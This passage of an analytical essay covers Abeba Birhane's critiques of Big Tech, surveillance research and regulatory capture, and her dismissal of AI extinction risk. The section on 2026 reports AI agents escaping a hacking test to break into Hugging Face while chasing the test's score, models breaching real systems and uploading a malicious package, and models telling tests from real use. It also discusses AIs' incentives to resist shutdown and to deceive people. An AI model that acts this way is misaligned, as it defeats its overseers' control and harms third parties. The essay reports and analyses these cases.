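*A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) repeats the "shallow" verdict and cites another review of FAccT, which found that quantitative work on fairness was displacing discussion of policy. Scholars have used the critique, but it can't explain the improvement from 2018 to 2021, which happened before it was published. Birhane's group, the AI Accountability Lab, remains active at the conference and lists three papers at FAccT 2026. One of them, *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examines the contracts that people in the EU accept when they use generative AI, and concludes that these contracts impose duties consumers cannot meet.

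### Algorithmic colonisation

Birhane's essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) compares large technology companies to colonial rulers, who took control of land, resources and institutions while claiming to help the people who lived there. She argues that the companies now seek similar control over the digital systems that people use to communicate, pay and learn, and that they also describe this as help. In her account, they rely on software instead of force and answer to shareholders.

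One of her examples is Facebook's project to map Africa's population from satellite images, which the company presented as humanitarian. Birhane objects that it makes a foreign company an authority on where Africans live. She also objects to describing Africa as "data-rich", because this treats people's lives as a raw material for others to extract. Imported systems reflect the assumptions of the places they come from, so they often suit African problems badly. They also crowd out local products and leave African countries dependent on foreign software. She concludes that AI for Africa should start from needs that African communities have themselves identified.

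Researchers could test country by country whether these products fit poorly and create dependence. The comparison with colonialism is harder to assess, and it is weakest on consent. Colonised peoples could not refuse their rulers, whereas African governments and customers often choose these products, and some of the companies selling them are African. Birhane's point about dependence partly answers this objection, because a choice means less once the local alternatives have gone. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on whether a country has real alternatives, which varies a lot between, for example, mobile payments and cloud computing.

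Others had also called for AI led by Africans before she did. The Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers, began in 2017, and Masakhane, a network that builds tools for African languages, began in 2019. In her essay, she stated sharply what this movement opposed.

*Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (2021), which Birhane wrote with Rediet Abebe and five others for FAccT, includes more African perspectives. The team interviewed African data experts and turned the interviews into stories about fictional characters. They argue that outsiders usually blame a lack of skills or equipment when data sharing fails. The characters face other obstacles, such as foreign partners who hold most of the power, communities with good reason to distrust data collectors, and rules designed for Western countries. These examples make the colonial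 argument more specific, though composite characters can't show how common each obstacle is.

### Computer vision and surveillance

Birhane and five co-authors contributed equally to *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), which traced how computer vision research feeds into patents. The study linked more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, the field's leading conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published it in 2025. Scimex carried the publisher's press release in *Big Brother IS watching you!* and stated in the headline that most computer vision research "is for spying on people".

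The figures behind such headlines are 90% of papers and 86% of patents. They come from 100 papers published from 2010 onwards and 100 patents that cite them, which the team read by hand, and not from the full collection of over 40,000 documents. They measure how many extracted data relating to humans. The team recorded the most specific target in each document:

| Target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
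| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal or social traces | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the 90% and 86%. The paper defines surveillance very broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. By that definition, a car that detects pedestrians to avoid hitting them is carrying out surveillance. The paper defends this breadth by arguing that the mere possibility of being monitored makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. That is a serious argument about cameras in public places, but it doesn't show that technology able to detect people is meant for spying on them.

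For the full collection, the team searched the patents for words that indicate human targets, after checking ten patents for each word. A paper counted as used in surveillance if any patent citing it contained such a word. By this measure, the share of patent-cited papers used in surveillance rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s, and the number of such papers rose more than fivefold. Much of the increase in number came from the field's growth, as the number of papers cited in any patent rose about three and a half times, from 664 to 2,327. Papers cited by many patents are also more likely to count, since one patent containing such a word is enough. Patents cite earlier work for many reasons, so a citation doesn't prove that the patented technology uses the paper's method.

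The study also criticises the field's habit of calling people "objects". One paper never mentions humans in its text, but the team found "person" in tiny print among the object classes in a figure. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Myra Cheng said the habit is "dehumanizing people quite literally". "Object" is a standard technical term for anything a program picks out in an image, so using it is poor evidence of an intention to conceal. But it makes papers about tracking people harder for outsiders to find.

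In a commentary that *Nature* ran alongside the study, Jathan Sadowski accepted its conclusion that academic research and surveillance are closely tied. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, reached a very different result in a separate count that was not a reply to the study. It estimated that less than 10% of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 concerned visual surveillance. CSET counted tasks such as facial recognition and crowd counting, and included English-language papers whether or not a patent cited them. Most of the gap probably comes from these choices. CSET's figure is closer to what most people mean by surveillance research, while Kalluri and colleagues show how much general-purpose work could contribute to surveillance.

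In the announcement from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane urged computer vision researchers to consider conscientious objection and to "collectively protest and cancel surveillance projects". Campaigners can cite the study as evidence, but it includes no example of a project that researchers cancelled because of it.

### How companies influence regulation

Her most recent large study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), classifies the ways AI companies bend regulation towards their own interests. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil. The resulting list has 27 mechanisms in five categories. The mechanisms include lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs, ignoring existing laws, and "ethics washing", which means posing as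 a guardian of ethics without doing much about it.

The team then applied the list to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a set that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. In their web summary, Birhane and colleagues write that all 100 date from around these events, but according to the paper only the Reuters articles do.

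They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, most often shaping public debate and evading the law, which included disputed readings of privacy and copyright rules. In 49 articles they also found an argument that served to justify such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These counts depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, while moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The coders also had difficulty applying the categories. Working separately, two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. For instance, one coder had treated a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government.

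Some of the categories also stretch the idea of capture. A company can break copyright law without capturing a regulator, and a minister who calls a rule burdensome may have reached that view independently. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Its call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency therefore has less support than the total of 249 might suggest. The list itself is more useful, because other researchers can test it.

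*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* examined the same problem through interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. Such activity often happens in private, so Reuters is less likely to report on it than on a lawsuit. The 3% figure for lobbying therefore probably reflects news coverage more than the amount of lobbying.

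The AI Accountability Lab has also tried to influence regulation directly. In March 2026 it sent the European Commission comments on proposed changes to EU digital law, and in April it signed a joint letter against narrowing the AI Act. The lab lists both as policy work, but they show only that it took part.

### Public recognition and the AI for Good dispute

Birhane is much better known than most academics in her field. *Time* magazine put her on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023. That year she also joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended an international scientific panel on AI in its final report. The body had several dozen members, so the report is weak evidence of her individual influence. She also built a large audience on Twitter, now X, and later moved to Bluesky. The press regularly covers her studies. TechCentral.ie, for example,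 reported on the regulatory capture paper and quoted her in *Trinity research warns of Big AI’s threat to rule of law*.

In July 2025 Birhane gave a keynote in Geneva at AI for Good, a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. She said afterwards that the organisers had gone through her slides with her shortly before the talk and demanded that she remove references to Palestine and Israel, replace "genocide" with "war crimes", and drop a slide accusing Meta of downloading data illegally. She gave the talk with altered slides, then publicly called the demands censorship.

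The ITU responded that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society. This general policy statement doesn't address the cuts she described. The statement and her account could both be true if the organisers accepted criticism of AI in general but objected to her naming a government and a company. The dispute brought her talk far more attention than a keynote usually gets, and many people who heard about it would have learned which slides the organisers had wanted her to remove.

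## Her rejection of extinction risk and the replies to it

Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Many AI safety researchers treat this as the most important question about AI. Birhane thinks focusing on it takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. She is just as sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match humans at most kinds of intellectual work. Many predictions of catastrophe depend on AGI being built.

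### What she has said

Her views on extinction risk are scattered across press interviews. In late 2023, she told Silicon Republic that the press hyped generative AI and that chatbots made things up. She also objected to AI companies helping to shape the EU's AI Act and that autumn's AI summit in Britain, comparing their involvement to "handing over cancer research to tobacco companies". The summit had focused on existential risk, but she didn't mention that risk in the interview.

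She was more direct in *Ensuring responsible and ethical design for AI*, an undated eolas Magazine interview from after she became an assistant professor at Trinity. She argued that the AGI story persists partly because it serves particular interests. Presenting AI as something that might soon be superintelligent or dangerous, she said, "draws attention, investment, and urgency", often at the expense of real social and environmental concerns. She called current models "prediction engines" with no understanding or agency.

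In the first half of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that a global pause in AI development would "likely be a good thing" because advanced systems might escape human control. It added that a pause would be pointless unless every company took part. Birhane said in the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'* that there was "no substantial evidence" that Claude was becoming autonomous. She said the models are unreliable and depend on layers of experts and contractors who check their code. She thought Anthropic wanted to shift responsibility from the people who design the system to the system itself.

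In these interviews, Birhane says that talk of superhuman AI distracts from present harm, that it serves the companies that spread it, and that today's systems aren't the kind of thing that could become such a threat. Only the last claim bears on whether the danger is real. She doesn't estimate the chance of extinction in any of the interviews, and she doesn't argue that no future system could cause it.

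She does think AI can do grave damage. She cited a deepfake video in evidence to an Irish parliamentary committee, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI poses major threat to democracy*. The video appeared to show the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the election, and tens of thousands of people viewed it on Facebook before Meta took it down.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

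Birhane told eolas Magazine that regulators were increasingly preoccupied with hypothetical risks and with "compute thresholds", which set developers' duties according to how much computation went into training a model. She would rather have safeguards against discrimination, exploitation and misinformation. The EU's AI Act includes both kinds of rule. It has a compute threshold, but it also regulates software that sorts job applicants and requires the training-data summaries that her lab grades.

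Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction argument step by step. They attribute it to nobody in particular and draw their examples from Timnit Gebru, a *Nature* editorial and the philosopher David Thorstad, among others. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
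- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

If it has these effects, the argument runs, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of these links. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a better explanation for this growth than alarm about extinction, and that it explains the alarm too. Technology executives had the power to dominate policy debates before extinction became a topic. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

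Some of their other evidence is weak. To show that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, they point out that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable". But a company would apologise for an embarrassing product even if it were steering discussion that way. They also accept that there can be real trade-offs between addressing present harm and addressing extinction risk. In their example, from Birhane's own field, someone worried about present harm might want to clean a training dataset of bias and toxic material, while someone worried about extinction might see little point in it.

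A better example for Birhane's side is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. The report is the nearest thing governments have to a shared scientific assessment of AI. It dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the report, it complements broader work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel, a kind of body that Birhane's UN advisory group had recommended. The change may be a division of labour, but if the panel doesn't take up the dropped subjects, they will have lost a prominent place in international policy.

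Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the most direct experimental test, published in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

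That is good evidence against one version of the argument, that frightening headlines distract people from discrimination. But Birhane's complaint is mostly about money and law. Parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings, so one issue can displace another there even if voters worry about both, and a survey can't show how a foundation divided its grants.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why attention to AI safety could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. If the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, more for safety means less for ethics. But alarm about safety might also increase the total, and some of the extra could go to ethics. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, cites a 2023 tally in which attention and resources for AI ethics rose after that spring's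 open letters about existential risk. He warns against drawing strong conclusions about the cause because so many other factors could have contributed. A tally also can't rule out that the total would have risen further without the letters.

Nobody has shown that discussing extinction risk reduces the overall resources for addressing present harms, and survey evidence suggests that it does not. Birhane's claim is more plausible for institutions with a fixed budget or page limit.

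### Who gains from the warning

A company can profit from warning that its AI might end the world, because the warning makes the product sound powerful enough to invest in and the company sound responsible. But a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits, just as high burglary figures can be accurate even though they help a salesman sell burglar alarms.

Birhane's comparison with tobacco also causes a problem for her. She said in 2023 that it is in such companies' interest "to hide the problems", and tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes kill. Swoboda and colleagues use tobacco and energy as examples of industries whose executives played down risks. An AI company that says its product could escape human control is doing the opposite. Birhane could reply that warning about a distant danger helps hide nearer ones. That is possible, but showing it would require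 evidence about what a particular company did.

Motives are hard to establish even in a single case. In the same Irish Examiner article, Ian Dodson, who runs a Dublin education company, explained Anthropic's post differently. He thought the company was trying to live up to its new reputation as the moral AI company after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. A pause would do Anthropic great harm, but it risks little by asking for one that depends on every competitor's agreement, so the post is weak evidence of either sincerity or cynicism.

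Many of the people who warn of extinction aren't selling anything. Academics, politicians and civil society members signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, so his warning is unlikely to have been marketing for either company. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

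Safety researchers speculate about motives too. Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss extinction risk because they see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He calls this speculative and doesn't name Birhane. His suggestion is no better as an argument against her than the marketing charge is against Anthropic.

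A company's motives matter when it holds all the evidence. Birhane said that Anthropic either had no evidence for its claims about Claude or wasn't sharing it. It is reasonable to want to see the data before believing a company's claims about its own product, whether it says the product is safe or dangerous.

### What language models lack, according to Birhane and McGann

Birhane makes her philosophical case against machine understanding in *Large models of what?* (2024), written with the psychologist Marek McGann. They work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which treats the mind as something a living body does in its surroundings, rather than as computation inside the head.

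Birhane and McGann argue that bold claims about language models rest on the mistaken assumptions that a language such as English is a complete thing a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. They see language as an activity that people do together, adjusting to each other as they go and using their bodies, through tone and gesture, as well as words. People also have something to lose when they talk, which Birhane and McGann call "precariousness", because a conversation can fail and damage a friendship or a reputation.

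Their example is "algospeak", the coded words people use to get past automated moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". Users invent these words because they want to be understood without losing their posts or accounts. A model can learn the words from text, but it has no account to lose and nobody it needs to reach. Birhane and McGann conclude that current language models can't be linguistic agents in the way people are.

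This is a serious account of what people do when they talk. A model's fluency doesn't refute it, because the account is compatible with a model producing fluent text. But the argument depends on the enactive view, and a critic who thinks language is mainly a way of encoding information will see less missing from the model.

In their 2021 audit of LAION-400M, Birhane and her co-authors had also questioned whether training on data scraped from the web could lead to AGI. She told eolas Magazine that models struggled with grade-school mathematics as the questions became more complex. She also cited an audit of summaries in which those written by humans were rated 81% coherent and those written by AI 47%.

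The same philosophy underlies an earlier dispute about whether robots could have rights. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk argue that robots are tools through which people act, so they aren't the kind of thing that could have rights. They consider the debate a first-world problem that draws attention away from biased machines, exploited workers and lost privacy, and they worry that it lets manufacturers avoid responsibility. David Gunkel, whose book *Robot Rights* (2018) makes the best-known case for taking the question seriously, thinks moral standing depends on how people relate to a thing, not on what it is made of or what goes on inside it. Both sides start from relationships, so they disagree less than they seem to. Gunkel's approach explains why someone might hesitate to kick a robot dog, but it doesn't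 show that the dog has any interests for a right to protect. Birhane and van Dijk have the stronger case about today's robots, though their point about priorities would be much weaker if a machine could suffer.

### What AI systems did in 2026

The evidence about mathematics is now badly out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The same month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI published Lean versions of both October proofs. Lean is a program that checks every logical step, so verifying them doesn't depend on the layers of human experts Birhane described. A general claim that models fail as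 problems get harder is therefore no longer accurate, though their abilities remain uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

Different evidence counts against her claim about autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

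Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between July and September. It had told Claude models in test instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

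Experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face break-in meant. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that it illustrated "the problem of misspecified goals", meaning goals that fail to capture what the designers wanted. Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the model had treated the internet as one more obstacle and wasn't "going rogue" in the science-fiction sense.

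Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, gave the interpretation closest to Birhane's view. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in, and that describing the models as autonomous lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making them look powerful. Birhane made her remark about "no substantial evidence" before these events and doesn't appear to have commented on them publicly.

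Khlaaf is probably right about the engineering, but a system can be autonomous even if the company behind it was careless. A dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone because the dog can act without being told to. The law may well treat AI the same way. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so describing the agents as autonomous hasn't prevented a lawsuit.

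The break-ins undercut Birhane's premise that these systems only do what people direct them to do, because hundreds of agents coordinated over many steps on something nobody had asked for. Neither the break-ins nor the proofs affect the argument about linguistic agency in *Large models of what?*, because an agent can break into a server or produce a proof without having a body or caring about a conversation. But the case for existential risk doesn't require linguistic agency either.

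Häggström's version of that case requires only that AI become far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control, and that its goals differ from ours in ways that matter. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve that goal. This can be true of a system that understands nothing in Birhane's sense, just as a chess program can trap an opponent's queen without caring who wins.

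Her best remaining argument concerns persuasion. Häggström thinks that an AI without robots would have to work through people, by deceiving and manipulating them. If doing that well takes a shared life and a stake in the conversation, AI's lack of these features, which Birhane and McGann describe, might limit its ability to persuade. The evidence so far doesn't favor this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing. Birhane herself told the parliamentary committee that generative AI produces convincing content "without any regard for truth or accuracy", which suggests that it can mislead people without being a linguistic agent.

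None of this makes extinction likely. The break-ins happened during hacking tests, and neither METR nor Anthropic described a plan to seize power. The agents seem to have been pursuing a better score. But the break-ins do show that a system can pursue a goal into places where its makers never meant it to go. That is one step in the argument for existential risk, and it had been easier to dismiss as speculation a year earlier.

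### Where the two sides agree

Birhane often stresses that people make AI and can decide how to use it. Some sceptics use a similar idea to argue against research on existential risk. They say AI is dangerous only in combination with careless or malicious people, so dealing with those people would also prevent a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues accept much of this, but they object that somebody still has to study the catastrophes to find out which human failings would cause them, and that with a superintelligent system there might be no second chance to learn.

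There is hardly any dispute about company accountability. In Associated Press' *AI industry is influencing the world*, Birhane said she had "zero confidence" that the industry would take up her recommendations. She said companies act when the law requires it or when their reputation suffers, so she wants strong, enforceable regulation. Many safety researchers want such regulation too. Häggström regards AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against those who want AI companies to race ahead with few rules.

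They also share a method. METR's investigation, like Birhane's, was an audit by outsiders, though it examined the behavior of agents rather than the contents of datasets. The need for such work is growing, since Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. In *AI for Good*, Birhane (2026) asks governments to demand sound empirical evidence before they accept companies' claims about AI's benefits. The same standard would suit claims about its dangers, and an investigator with access to the logs could supply some of the evidence she found lacking in Anthropic's post.

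The two sides might agree about the size of models. Birhane has long opposed the industry's pursuit of scale and prefers small systems built by communities. In 2023 she gave the example of a Māori speech tool in NewZealand, whose makers recorded and labelled their own voices to help revive their language. A pause in building the most advanced systems would not affect a project like that, but it would stop much of what she criticises. She dismissed Anthropic's call for such a pause because she didn't believe the company's reasons.
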